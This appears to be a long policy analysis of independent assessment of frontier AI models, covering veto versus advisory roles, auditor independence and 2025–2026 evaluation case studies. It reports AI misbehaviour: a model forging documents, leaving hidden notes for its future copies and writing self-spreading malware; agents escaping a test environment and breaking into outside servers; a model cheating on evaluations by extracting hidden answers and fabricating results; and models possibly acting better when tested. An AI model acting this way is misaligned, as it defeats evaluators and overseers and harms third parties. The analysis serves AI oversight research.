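Even a developer that saw everything might decide badly, because other people would suffer most of the damage from a cyberattack or a pandemic. The third premise, however, assumes that whoever has the most information will use it for the right purpose. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), like Newman and colleagues, did not want developers to decide alone. They called for users, civil society and policymakers to have trustworthy information that they could use to influence the decisions.

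An assessor's incentives are imperfect too. It receives none of the revenue from a release and loses little when a useful model is withheld, but people will blame it if a model it approved causes a disaster. That could make it too cautious, while an assessor that depends on developers for its income could be too lenient. The developer has better information, but the assessor may have better incentives. Which of them would decide better depends on how large these differences in information and incentives are.

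### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit *B* and causes harm *H* with probability *p*, so the expected harm is *pH*. Society gains from the release if *B* > *pH*. The developer receives the whole benefit but bears only a share *s* of the harm, so it releases the model if *B* > *s* · *pH*.

The benefit is either 20 or 300, and the expected harm is 10, 50 or 200. All six combinations are equally likely. The developer knows both numbers. The assessor wants what is best for society and knows the expected harm, but only the average benefit, which is 160. If it has a veto, it approves models with an expected harm of 10 or 50 and rejects those with 200.

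| *B* | *pH* | Net benefit to society | Developer releases at *s* = 0.05 | Developer releases at *s* = 0.6 | Assessor passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | Yes (20 > 0.5) | Yes (20 > 6) | Yes |
| 20 | 50 | −30 | Yes (20 > 2.5) | No (20 < 30) | Yes |
| 20 | 200 | −180 | Yes (20 > 10) | No (20 < 120) | No |
| 300 | 10 | 290 | Yes (300 > 0.5) | Yes (300 > 6) | Yes |
| 300 | 50 | 250 | Yes (300 > 2.5) | Yes (300 > 30) | Yes |
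| 300 | 200 | 100 | Yes (300 > 10) | Yes (300 > 120) | No |

With a share of 0.05, the developer releases everything. The average net benefit is

(10 − 30 − 180 + 290 + 250 + 100) / 6 = 440 / 6 ≈ 73.3.

If the assessor has a veto, it blocks both models with an expected harm of 200, and the average rises to

(10 − 30 + 290 + 250) / 6 = 520 / 6 ≈ 86.7.

The assessor mistakenly passes a model that does slightly more harm than good and blocks one that would have brought a net benefit of 100. But it also prevents a loss of 180, which more than makes up for the lost benefit. Advice would have achieved nothing here, because the developer already knows the expected harm and releases the model anyway.

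With a share of 0.6, the developer no longer releases the two models that do more harm than good. If it decides alone, the average is

(10 + 290 + 250 + 100) / 6 = 650 / 6 ≈ 108.3,

which is the best possible result. With a veto, the valuable but risky model is lost, and the average falls to

(10 + 290 + 250) / 6 = 550 / 6 ≈ 91.7.

The order switches at *s* = 0.1, where the developer bears 20 of an expected harm of 200. That equals what it would earn from the less useful model, so it no longer gains by releasing the worst of the six.

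If the assessor knew the benefits as well, it could achieve 108.3 even when the developer bears only 5% of the harm. At that share, society loses 21.7 from the assessor's missing information and 35 from the developer's poor incentives. The argument for an advisory role includes only the first loss.

A veto can also do more damage than the developer's incentives do. If an overcautious assessor passed only models with an expected harm of 10, the average at *s* = 0.05 would fall to (10 + 290) / 6 = 50, below the 73.3 that the developer achieves alone.

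The example leaves out, among other things, the errors real assessors make in measuring *p*. Suppose the assessor mistakes an expected harm of 50 for 200, and 200 for 50, in a fraction *q* of those cases. The average under the veto becomes (520 − 300*q*) / 6, which drops below 73.3 once *q* exceeds about 0.27. An assessor with four days for its tests could well be wrong that often.

Averaging also makes a 2% chance of losing 10,000 equal to a certain loss of 200, but society may care far more about avoiding a catastrophe it could not recover from, which would favour the veto. Effects on rivals could favour either side, because a refusal may send customers to a more dangerous competitor and a release may encourage competitors to lower their own safeguards.

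The developer in the example also collects the entire benefit, whereas a real one shares it with its customers. If it received only half of *B*, a harm share of 0.05 would lead to the same decisions as a share of 0.1 does in the example, and the case for the veto would disappear. Finally, an assessor could learn about the benefit from the developer's behaviour. When *s* is above 0.1, a developer that still wants to release a model with an expected harm of 200 must expect the large benefit, so an assessor that knew this would approve the release.

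### Making developers pay for harm

If the main problem is that developers bear too little of the harm, the law could hold them liable for more of the damage their models cause. In the example, when the developer decides alone, raising *s* from 0.05 to just above 0.1 lifts the average from 73.3 to 103.3. That is better than the average under the assessor's veto, and nobody outside the company needs to know the benefits. Liability thus still uses the superior information that the argument for an advisory role attributes to developers, and it strengthens their weak incentive to avoid harm, which that argument leaves out.

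Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with assets worth 500 has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 10,000. The expected harm is 200, but even if the developer is legally liable for all the damage, its expected loss is only 2% of 500, or 10. This is 5% of the expected harm, so *s* is still 0.05. Compulsory insurance could increase the money available, but an insurer's assets are limited too.

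Victims may also be unable to prove their case. A firm that loses money to a phishing gang would have to find out which model wrote the messages, and perhaps show that the gang could not have succeeded without it. California's fines for breaching a published framework do not require such proof, but they are too small to add much to the share of a multibillion-dollar harm that a developer bears.

Liability is therefore most useful for common, traceable damage, such as losses from faulty software. It is weakest against the rare catastrophes that outside tests of biological and cyber capabilities are meant to prevent, and the case for giving someone other than the developer a say in the release is strongest for those risks.

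### What economists say about advice and delegation

Economists have studied when a decision-maker should listen to an expert and when to let the expert decide. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an expert who knows something the decision-maker does not and wants a somewhat different outcome. The expert sends a message, and the decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both.

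Suppose a model's danger can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the assessor knows it. The developer wants the strength of its safeguards to equal the danger, but the assessor wants it to be 0.1 higher. If the developer took every report literally, the assessor would report 0.5 when the danger was 0.4. The developer knows this and discounts the report, so the assessor can't credibly report an exact figure.

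The assessor can still credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The developer then sets its safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.65 if the danger is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. When the danger is 0.3, the assessor wants safeguards of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying about which side of 0.3 the danger is on. If it wanted safeguards 0.25 or more above the developer's choice, it could not credibly report anything.

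Crawford and Sobel proved under fairly general conditions that the expert's reports are this coarse, and that advice becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences converge. For AI, then, advice works best when the developer cares about harm nearly as much as the assessor does, and worst when it cares least. But in their model, the decision-maker cannot check the message. A developer can try out a prompt that breaks its safeguards, so a tester can report that finding exactly, however much their preferences differ. The result therefore applies mainly to judgements, such as how likely terrorists are to misuse a model.

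Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared taking advice with handing over the decision. In the simple case above, a developer that let the assessor set the safeguards would always get them 0.1 too high, a squared error of 0.01. If it only took advice, it would learn only whether the danger was above or below 0.3, and its average squared error would be about 0.031, so it does better by letting the assessor decide. The developer would do better to ignore the assessor and set the safeguards at 0.5 only if the two disagreed by more than about 0.29. Dessein found more generally that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed agent unless their interests diverge too much relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

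The lesson for AI depends on who counts as the expert. A specialist laboratory may be the expert on what a model can do in biology, and a developer would then gain by accepting its finding as binding. A government can regard the developer as the expert on the release as a whole, and the same result then favours leaving the decision with the company unless its interests diverge sharply from the public's. Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the agent usually makes the decision-maker worse off, except when their interests are in extreme conflict. Similarly, the veto in the worked example helps only if the developer bears less than a tenth of the harm.

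These results assume a choice along a scale, where too much is as bad as too little. That assumption suits setting the strength of a safeguard better than deciding whether to release a model. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied yes-or-no decisions in which the agent gains privately from acceptance, like a loan officer whose pay depends on completed loans. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses. An unbiased judge accepts a project when the evidence suggests it is good. An agent with a private bonus as large as that gain accepts it even when the evidence suggests it is bad by up to two to one.

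For a yes-or-no choice, advice and delegation lead to the same decisions if the decision-maker has no information of her own and the agent's bias is small. If the bias is so large that she would ignore the agent's advice, delegation is worse. So Dessein's case for delegating mostly doesn't apply to such choices.

When the decision-maker also has evidence of her own, listening to the agent and then deciding is better than either delegating or requiring both to agree. An agent who knows that someone else must also approve has less reason to be careful about saying yes. A veto over releases works like such a requirement, because the developer and the assessor must both be willing to go ahead. This suggests that a well-informed public authority might do better to hear the developer's case and decide for itself. However, the result carries over only in part, because both parties in the model have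 evidence on whether the project is good, while an assessor may have evidence about harm and a developer evidence about benefits.

The prospect of a veto may also change which models a developer tries to release. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) showed that a veto can be better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict, provided it leads the agent to drop poor proposals it would otherwise make. In the worked example, each model's risks are fixed before the developer submits it. If the threat of refusal made developers improve their safeguards before submission, the veto would be worth more than the calculation suggests, and most of its benefit would come without anyone using it.

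The effect of a veto also depends on what happens after a refusal. In *Veto-Based Delegation*, Mylovanov (2004) proved for a theoretical model without payments between the parties that a veto with the right default can achieve any outcome that gives the informed party no reason to misreport. For a frontier AI model, the default could be release to vetted customers only, or continued sale of the previous model, rather than a permanent ban. Third Way wants the defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first, and any decision to block a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. If the default is a limited release, an assessor who underestimates a model's benefits does less damage by refusing it.

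## Whether an assessor's findings are independent enough to rely on

The calculations so far assume that assessors report what they find. A developer may be able to influence what they report, and has more reason to do so when the findings are more likely to delay a launch. Suppose a delayed launch would cost a developer $100 million. If an adverse report from an advisory assessor leads to a delay one time in ten, avoiding the report is worth about $10 million to the developer. If the assessor has a veto, avoiding an adverse report is worth the full $100 million. Precautions that keep an adviser honest may therefore be too weak for an assessor that can block a release.

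An assessor can favour a developer without being bribed, because most test results leave room for judgement. An assessor that wants to stay on good terms with the developer can stop testing a little early, blame an odd result on a faulty test or choose milder wording.

### How developers can influence assessors

A developer that can choose its assessor does not need to ask for leniency, because it can pick one whose past reports it liked. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI also has the right to approve the staff Transluce sends, which lets it screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable concerns for a company that lets outsiders see its secrets, but the public cannot easily tell whether OpenAI rejected someone for another reason.

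Money is a more obvious threat to independence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are so small that losing one client could threaten their survival. An assessor's staff may own shares they cannot yet sell in a developer they used to work for, or may hope to work for a developer later. The paper cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically biased findings in management's favour.

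A developer may want to buy its assessor. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, now one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that might later sell itself to a developer has a strong incentive not to offend it.

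An unpaid assessor can also want to be invited back. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. However, the two organisations intend to follow the first assessment with a more complete one in early 2027, and they have not settled the details. A second invitation may be as valuable to a research organisation whose work depends on access as a second contract is to a commercial firm.

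A developer can also weaken an assessment by limiting assessors' access, without interfering with their conclusions. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Mother Jones reported that the three outside researchers who investigated initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six. It also reported that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even if the investigators were entirely independent, they may have missed something important.

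The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client, and Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. But we can't tell from one scandal how much such incentives distort audits in general, or whether removing them would help.

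### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with several changes:

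- The factory received a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing one.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technicians returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

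Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that exceeded the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully about the factories that had not hired them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people. The factories also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

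The trial is strong evidence that auditors can be badly biased when the company they audit hires them, and that different incentives can correct much of the bias. It also shows that more truthful reports can change what companies do. But because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the fear of being caught by a back-check.

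### What carries over to AI

AI developers also usually choose their assessors, and some pay them, so the same temptation exists, though it may be weaker. Many AI assessors are non-profits whose staff chose the work because they worry about dangerous AI, and their reputation depends on finding problems. A consultant in Gujarat who sold routine audits to many factories had less reason to care. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much false reporting a similar reform would remove in AI.

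Back-checking would also be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where a technician could repeat a measurement with standard equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. A second organisation could rerun an automated test on the same version of a model, and a large difference in the results would reveal a mistake or misconduct. But if two experts disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities, no agreed instrument can show who is right. Back-checks would therefore be less useful for overall judgements of risk, which matter most to a release decision, than for test results.

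Random assignment requires auditors who can replace one another. An organisation that tests models' biological skills cannot replace one that studies scheming, and the field has only a few dozen organisations. A random draw might therefore have only two or three qualified candidates, each of which would expect to assess the same developer again.

The auditors in Gujarat also reported to a regulator that could punish a factory for breaking a numerical limit. The factories presumably cut their emissions because an honest report was now likely to cause them trouble. Making AI assessors similarly independent might make their reports more accurate without making models safer if developers remained free to ignore the reports.

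### The pledges and the evaluators' conditions

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged on 12 September to do the same there. This would address one way a company can influence assessors, since outsiders are much harder to steer when they can examine things for themselves.

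Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, a non-profit, in October. METR's staff would get "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in categories it said had a high risk of leaking, such as model architectures, the basic designs of its models.

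This exception could matter for safety. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice bad intentions. Some OpenAI researchers worried that new architectures could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. An assessor who cannot see the design could still test how the model behaves, but would find it harder to judge how far to trust its written reasoning.

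Six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published minimum conditions for such arrangements, with more than 100 signatories. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of several evaluation organisations, all signing in a personal capacity. Beyond the rule against payment that depends on findings, the signatories asked for the following:

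- No developer should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it.
- Several organisations should take part and be free to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should control their own reports, publish their methods and the terms of their access, and have direct contact with the company's board.
- The company should not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and the evaluator's funding should survive such findings.
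- Evaluators should have the same relevant access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Under these conditions, a company may remove information from a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. Some of the people proposing the conditions run organisations that would gain access, influence and funding from them. But most of the conditions address a specific way a developer could bias the result, and readers can judge them on that basis.

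### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to control them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
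- Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire is to help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs.

Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's, as thezvi also noted. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which he considers a primary function of an embedded evaluator.

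Press reports said that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI wrote that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than an employee's access. Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Both organizations' own statements therefore show that the criticism is correct on this point.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, went further and questioned whether the assessments were independent at all. Some of its evidence holds up. The magazine reported that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement. Sydney Von Arx's assertion to NPR that only two of the four assessors could speak to staff also fits OpenAI's text, which mentions conversations with researchers when describing Apollo Research's and Transluce's access but not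 METR's.

Elsewhere, the magazine made the terms sound more restrictive than they are. It called METR's access undefined, although OpenAI had said this would include versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour and the results of monitoring. OpenAI also wrote that METR would set its own priorities within the chosen training run. The article said Transluce could see only what OpenAI had approved in advance, but Transluce can ask for more during the assessment. OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it received and how this affected its conclusions.

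The assessors can probably reach their own conclusions on the questions they are given. OpenAI has more influence over which questions they ask and what evidence they see. An assessor with a narrow task may honestly report that it found nothing wrong, and the public may take this as a judgement on the whole company.

### Three dismissals

Outside assessors learn much of what they know about a company from its employees. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

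OpenAI wrote on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company also said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers described in an open letter, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not say publicly what the further breach was. In an earlier statement, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures".

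The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. The letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

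The Wall Street Journal adds that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about its models' designs. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. They may have done this to hide a leak, but many people use disappearing messages for privacy. Without seeing the messages or OpenAI's evidence, an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

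The dismissals could make assessments less reliable whichever side is right. If the researchers leaked trade secrets, OpenAI had good reason to tighten its rules, and employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors. If OpenAI punished them for helping outsiders, employees have even more reason to keep quiet. Wang said that the dismissals sent this message to those who remained. In its reply to the letter, OpenAI said that it encourages critical debate and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

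Under the November agreements, Apollo Research may not publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The procedure protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also means that when an employee warns Apollo about a problem, the public may learn only that some information was left out.

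### Access and openness

An assessor with deeper access to a company is often less free to publish what it finds. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could study internal code and documents, and they gave the company a 61-page report. But they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

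The autumn agreements allow more openness, particularly about what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI can keep from publication | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, July to August 2026 | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive information within it | It could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed |
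| Apollo Research, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce, from December 2026 | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results about models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

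Transluce's restriction on internal models covers a new model until OpenAI releases it, so the public cannot learn of a problem from Transluce in time to object to the launch. OpenAI's managers can, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. It helps that the committee can check the evidence behind the public report, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

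Some secrecy is justified, since the details of a flaw could help an attacker. CNA reported that developers also worry that an evaluator's staff might take information to rivals. But if the evidence stays secret, readers have to decide whether to trust the assessor.

Suppose that 20 of 100 models are too dangerous to release. An independent assessor passes the 80 safe models and 2 of the dangerous ones, so about 2.4% of the 82 models it passes are dangerous. An assessor under the developer's influence passes all 100, so its approval provides no information and the risk remains 20%. If readers cannot see the evidence and think the two kinds of assessor are equally likely, the chance that a passed model is dangerous is 11 in 91, or about 12%. That is about five times the risk when they know the assessor is independent.

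In the example, however, an adverse finding is convincing even if readers doubt the assessor's independence, because only an independent assessor ever fails a model. In practice too, criticism from an assessor that the developer chose and paid is more credible than praise. An assessor that is independent of the developer may still have a motive to find danger, perhaps because alarming results attract attention and donations, and in that case its favorable findings are more credible than its adverse ones.

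METR took a middle course with its Frontier Risk Report. It first prepared a private report for each participating company. Readers of the public report got more facts than the companies would otherwise have published, but each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

### Remedies and what they cost

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million annually, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

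Paying assessors from a shared fund would remove the direct link between an assessor's findings and its next payment, much as central payment did in Gujarat. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the results can stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest the Frontier Model Forum as a convener and source of initial funding, which would be quick but would let the industry shape the fund from the start. Philanthropic donations would avoid dependence on developers, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A compulsory levy would be more secure but would require a law.

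A public body could also assign assessors to developers. This would prevent developers from choosing their own assessors, which a fund would not do if developers controlled it or could refuse its selections. However, the public body would need enough expertise to match assessors to risks, and governments have interests of their own. A government that wants its national companies to beat foreign competitors might choose lenient assessors, and one in dispute with a company might choose hostile ones. Publishing the selection criteria and drawing at random from a list of qualified organisations would make both harder, though the small number of assessors would limit the effect.

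Rotating assessors stops them from becoming too attached to one company. Koivula and Tlaie want any assessor that works with a single developer to be replaced after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain must be. But a new assessor has to learn how the developer's systems work, which might take up much of the few days or weeks it has for each assessment.

A cooling-off period temporarily bars people from moving between a developer and its assessor, or from working on assessments of a former employer. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include such periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Cooling-off periods make it less tempting for assessors to please a future employer. However, former employees of developers are among the few people who understand frontier models well, so a long period would keep out some of the best assessors. Until the period ends,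 a former employee could instead assess other companies' models and disclose any shares they hold.

Giving the assessor editorial control burdens a developer less than most of these measures, provided the developer can still protect real secrets. The assessor then decides what its report concludes, so the developer cannot soften the conclusion. Editorial control helps readers little if the developer can remove the evidence, so the right to disclose removals matters too. An assessor could publish the number of removals, the reason for each and any conclusion it had to weaken. A second assessor with access to the unredacted report could then confirm that the evidence supports the public version, though more people would see the secrets.

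The safeguards an assessor needs depend on whether its findings advise or decide. For advice, it may be enough that the assessor has editorial control of its report and fully discloses its funding, its access and any material removed, because readers can discount a report they distrust and the developer is still responsible for its decision. If an assessor can hold or veto a release, discounting its report later does not help people already harmed by a lenient approval. The developer should then neither choose nor pay the assessor directly, and somebody else should regularly check the assessor's results. The arrangements of autumn 2026 do not meet that standard. OpenAI chose its assessors and controls much of their access, so their approval would be a weak basis for a binding decision, though their criticism may be well worth heeding.

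## What developers did with outside findings

An accurate and independent report affects a release only if the developer acts on it. Enough is public about six outside assessments in 2025 and 2026 to compare what the assessor could see, how long it had, what it found, whether it advised on release, and how the developer responded.

| Assessment | What the assessor could see | Time | Advice on release | What the developer did |
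|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | An early version of the model | Unclear | Do not deploy this version, even internally | Changed the model, then released it |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report (February to March 2026) | The uncensored report and answers to questions | Three weeks | None | Revised the report; the model was already on sale |
| METR inside Anthropic (March 2026) | Internal monitoring and security systems, and staff | Three weeks | None | Repaired some of the weaknesses |
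| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | The model with and without safeguards, and its reasoning | Unclear | None | Released the model |
| METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI (July to August 2026) | Material about an attack by OpenAI's agents, but not the model involved | Six days | None | Deactivated a model that took part |
| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The model with its cyber classifiers off | Unclear | None reported | Released the model with safeguards on |

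### A warning about Claude Opus 4

Only Apollo Research advised against deployment. Anthropic had hired Apollo to check an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, in case the company's own tests missed something. Anthropic published Apollo's conclusions in the system card for the finished model.

Apollo found that the early version practised strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before. In some tests, the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malicious programs. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. However, the model schemed so often that Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

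Anthropic agreed with much of this. Its staff had seen similar behaviour and traced most of it to a fault that made the early version obey harmful standing instructions. They had accidentally left out the only training data that dealt with such instructions, and they made several changes to correct the fault. They also noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", which made the risk in ordinary use hard to estimate. Even so, they called the increase over the previous model "highly concerning".

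Anthropic released the repaired model without having Apollo's tests repeated on it. Based on similar tests of its own, the company believed that the final version behaved about as well as other models on the market. It followed Apollo's advice about the earlier version, at least as far as customers were concerned, but relied on its own judgement in releasing the final one. That judgement may well have been right, but no outsider had checked that the repair worked on the tests that exposed the problem. Delaying the release until Apollo had repeated those tests would have provided that check.

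Outsiders also cannot tell whether Apollo's advice changed anything. Anthropic already knew about the problem and would have had good commercial reasons to fix it, though the advice may have made the repair more urgent.

### Reviews that came after the release

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had a more visible effect, though on the reports rather than on any release. METR (2025) published the first review in October 2025, when customers were already using the models it covered, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The next review covered Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage.

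According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received Anthropic's draft report on 11 February 2026, including five passages that the company planned to withhold from the public. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent its comments on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections to Anthropic's argument. First, Anthropic had observed the model in staged situations, and METR thought the model might recognise these as tests and behave better in them. Second, METR saw little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally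 said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after a follow-up that may have pressured them.

The revised report allowed METR to drop two objections it had rated as significant and six minor ones. METR also recommended stronger tests of dangerous abilities and much wider monitoring of how employees use Claude for programming. It gave no advice on whether Anthropic should keep selling the model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the whole review, but it obtained only one change, to the wording of a minor point.

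METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its review's conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An assessor who has to approve a model before release cannot have this kind of evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May, in its second review of Opus 4.6, that the company's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had again relied on a small survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests of the model.

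If METR had held a veto in February, it might therefore have blocked a model whose risk in this area it considered very low in May. That decision might have been defensible, but it would have been based more on the quality of Anthropic's report than on the danger of the model.

Later reviews also took time. METR published its comments on two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

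### Three answers from one test

METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI launched it. METR could use the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its risks.

METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon. A horizon of 10 hours means a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it treated the cheating.

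| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats may also be able to do the task without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

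METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. If the law had required a delay for every model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have passed under METR's standard method and failed under the other two, so the release would have depended on a technical choice about scoring.

METR still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. The conclusion may be sound, but it depended partly on the developer's own evidence, because OpenAI had supplied those scores.

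METR also warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI had to approve the published summary, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review.

OpenAI made the model generally available after a preview and what it called its "most extensive evaluation period yet". According to Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. OpenAI could accept METR's findings and still release the model because METR had not said that the cheating made the model too dangerous.

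METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because it was easy to see and OpenAI's monitoring had caught similar incidents inside the company. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thought outsiders could not rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to internal systems.

### Government findings published after the launch

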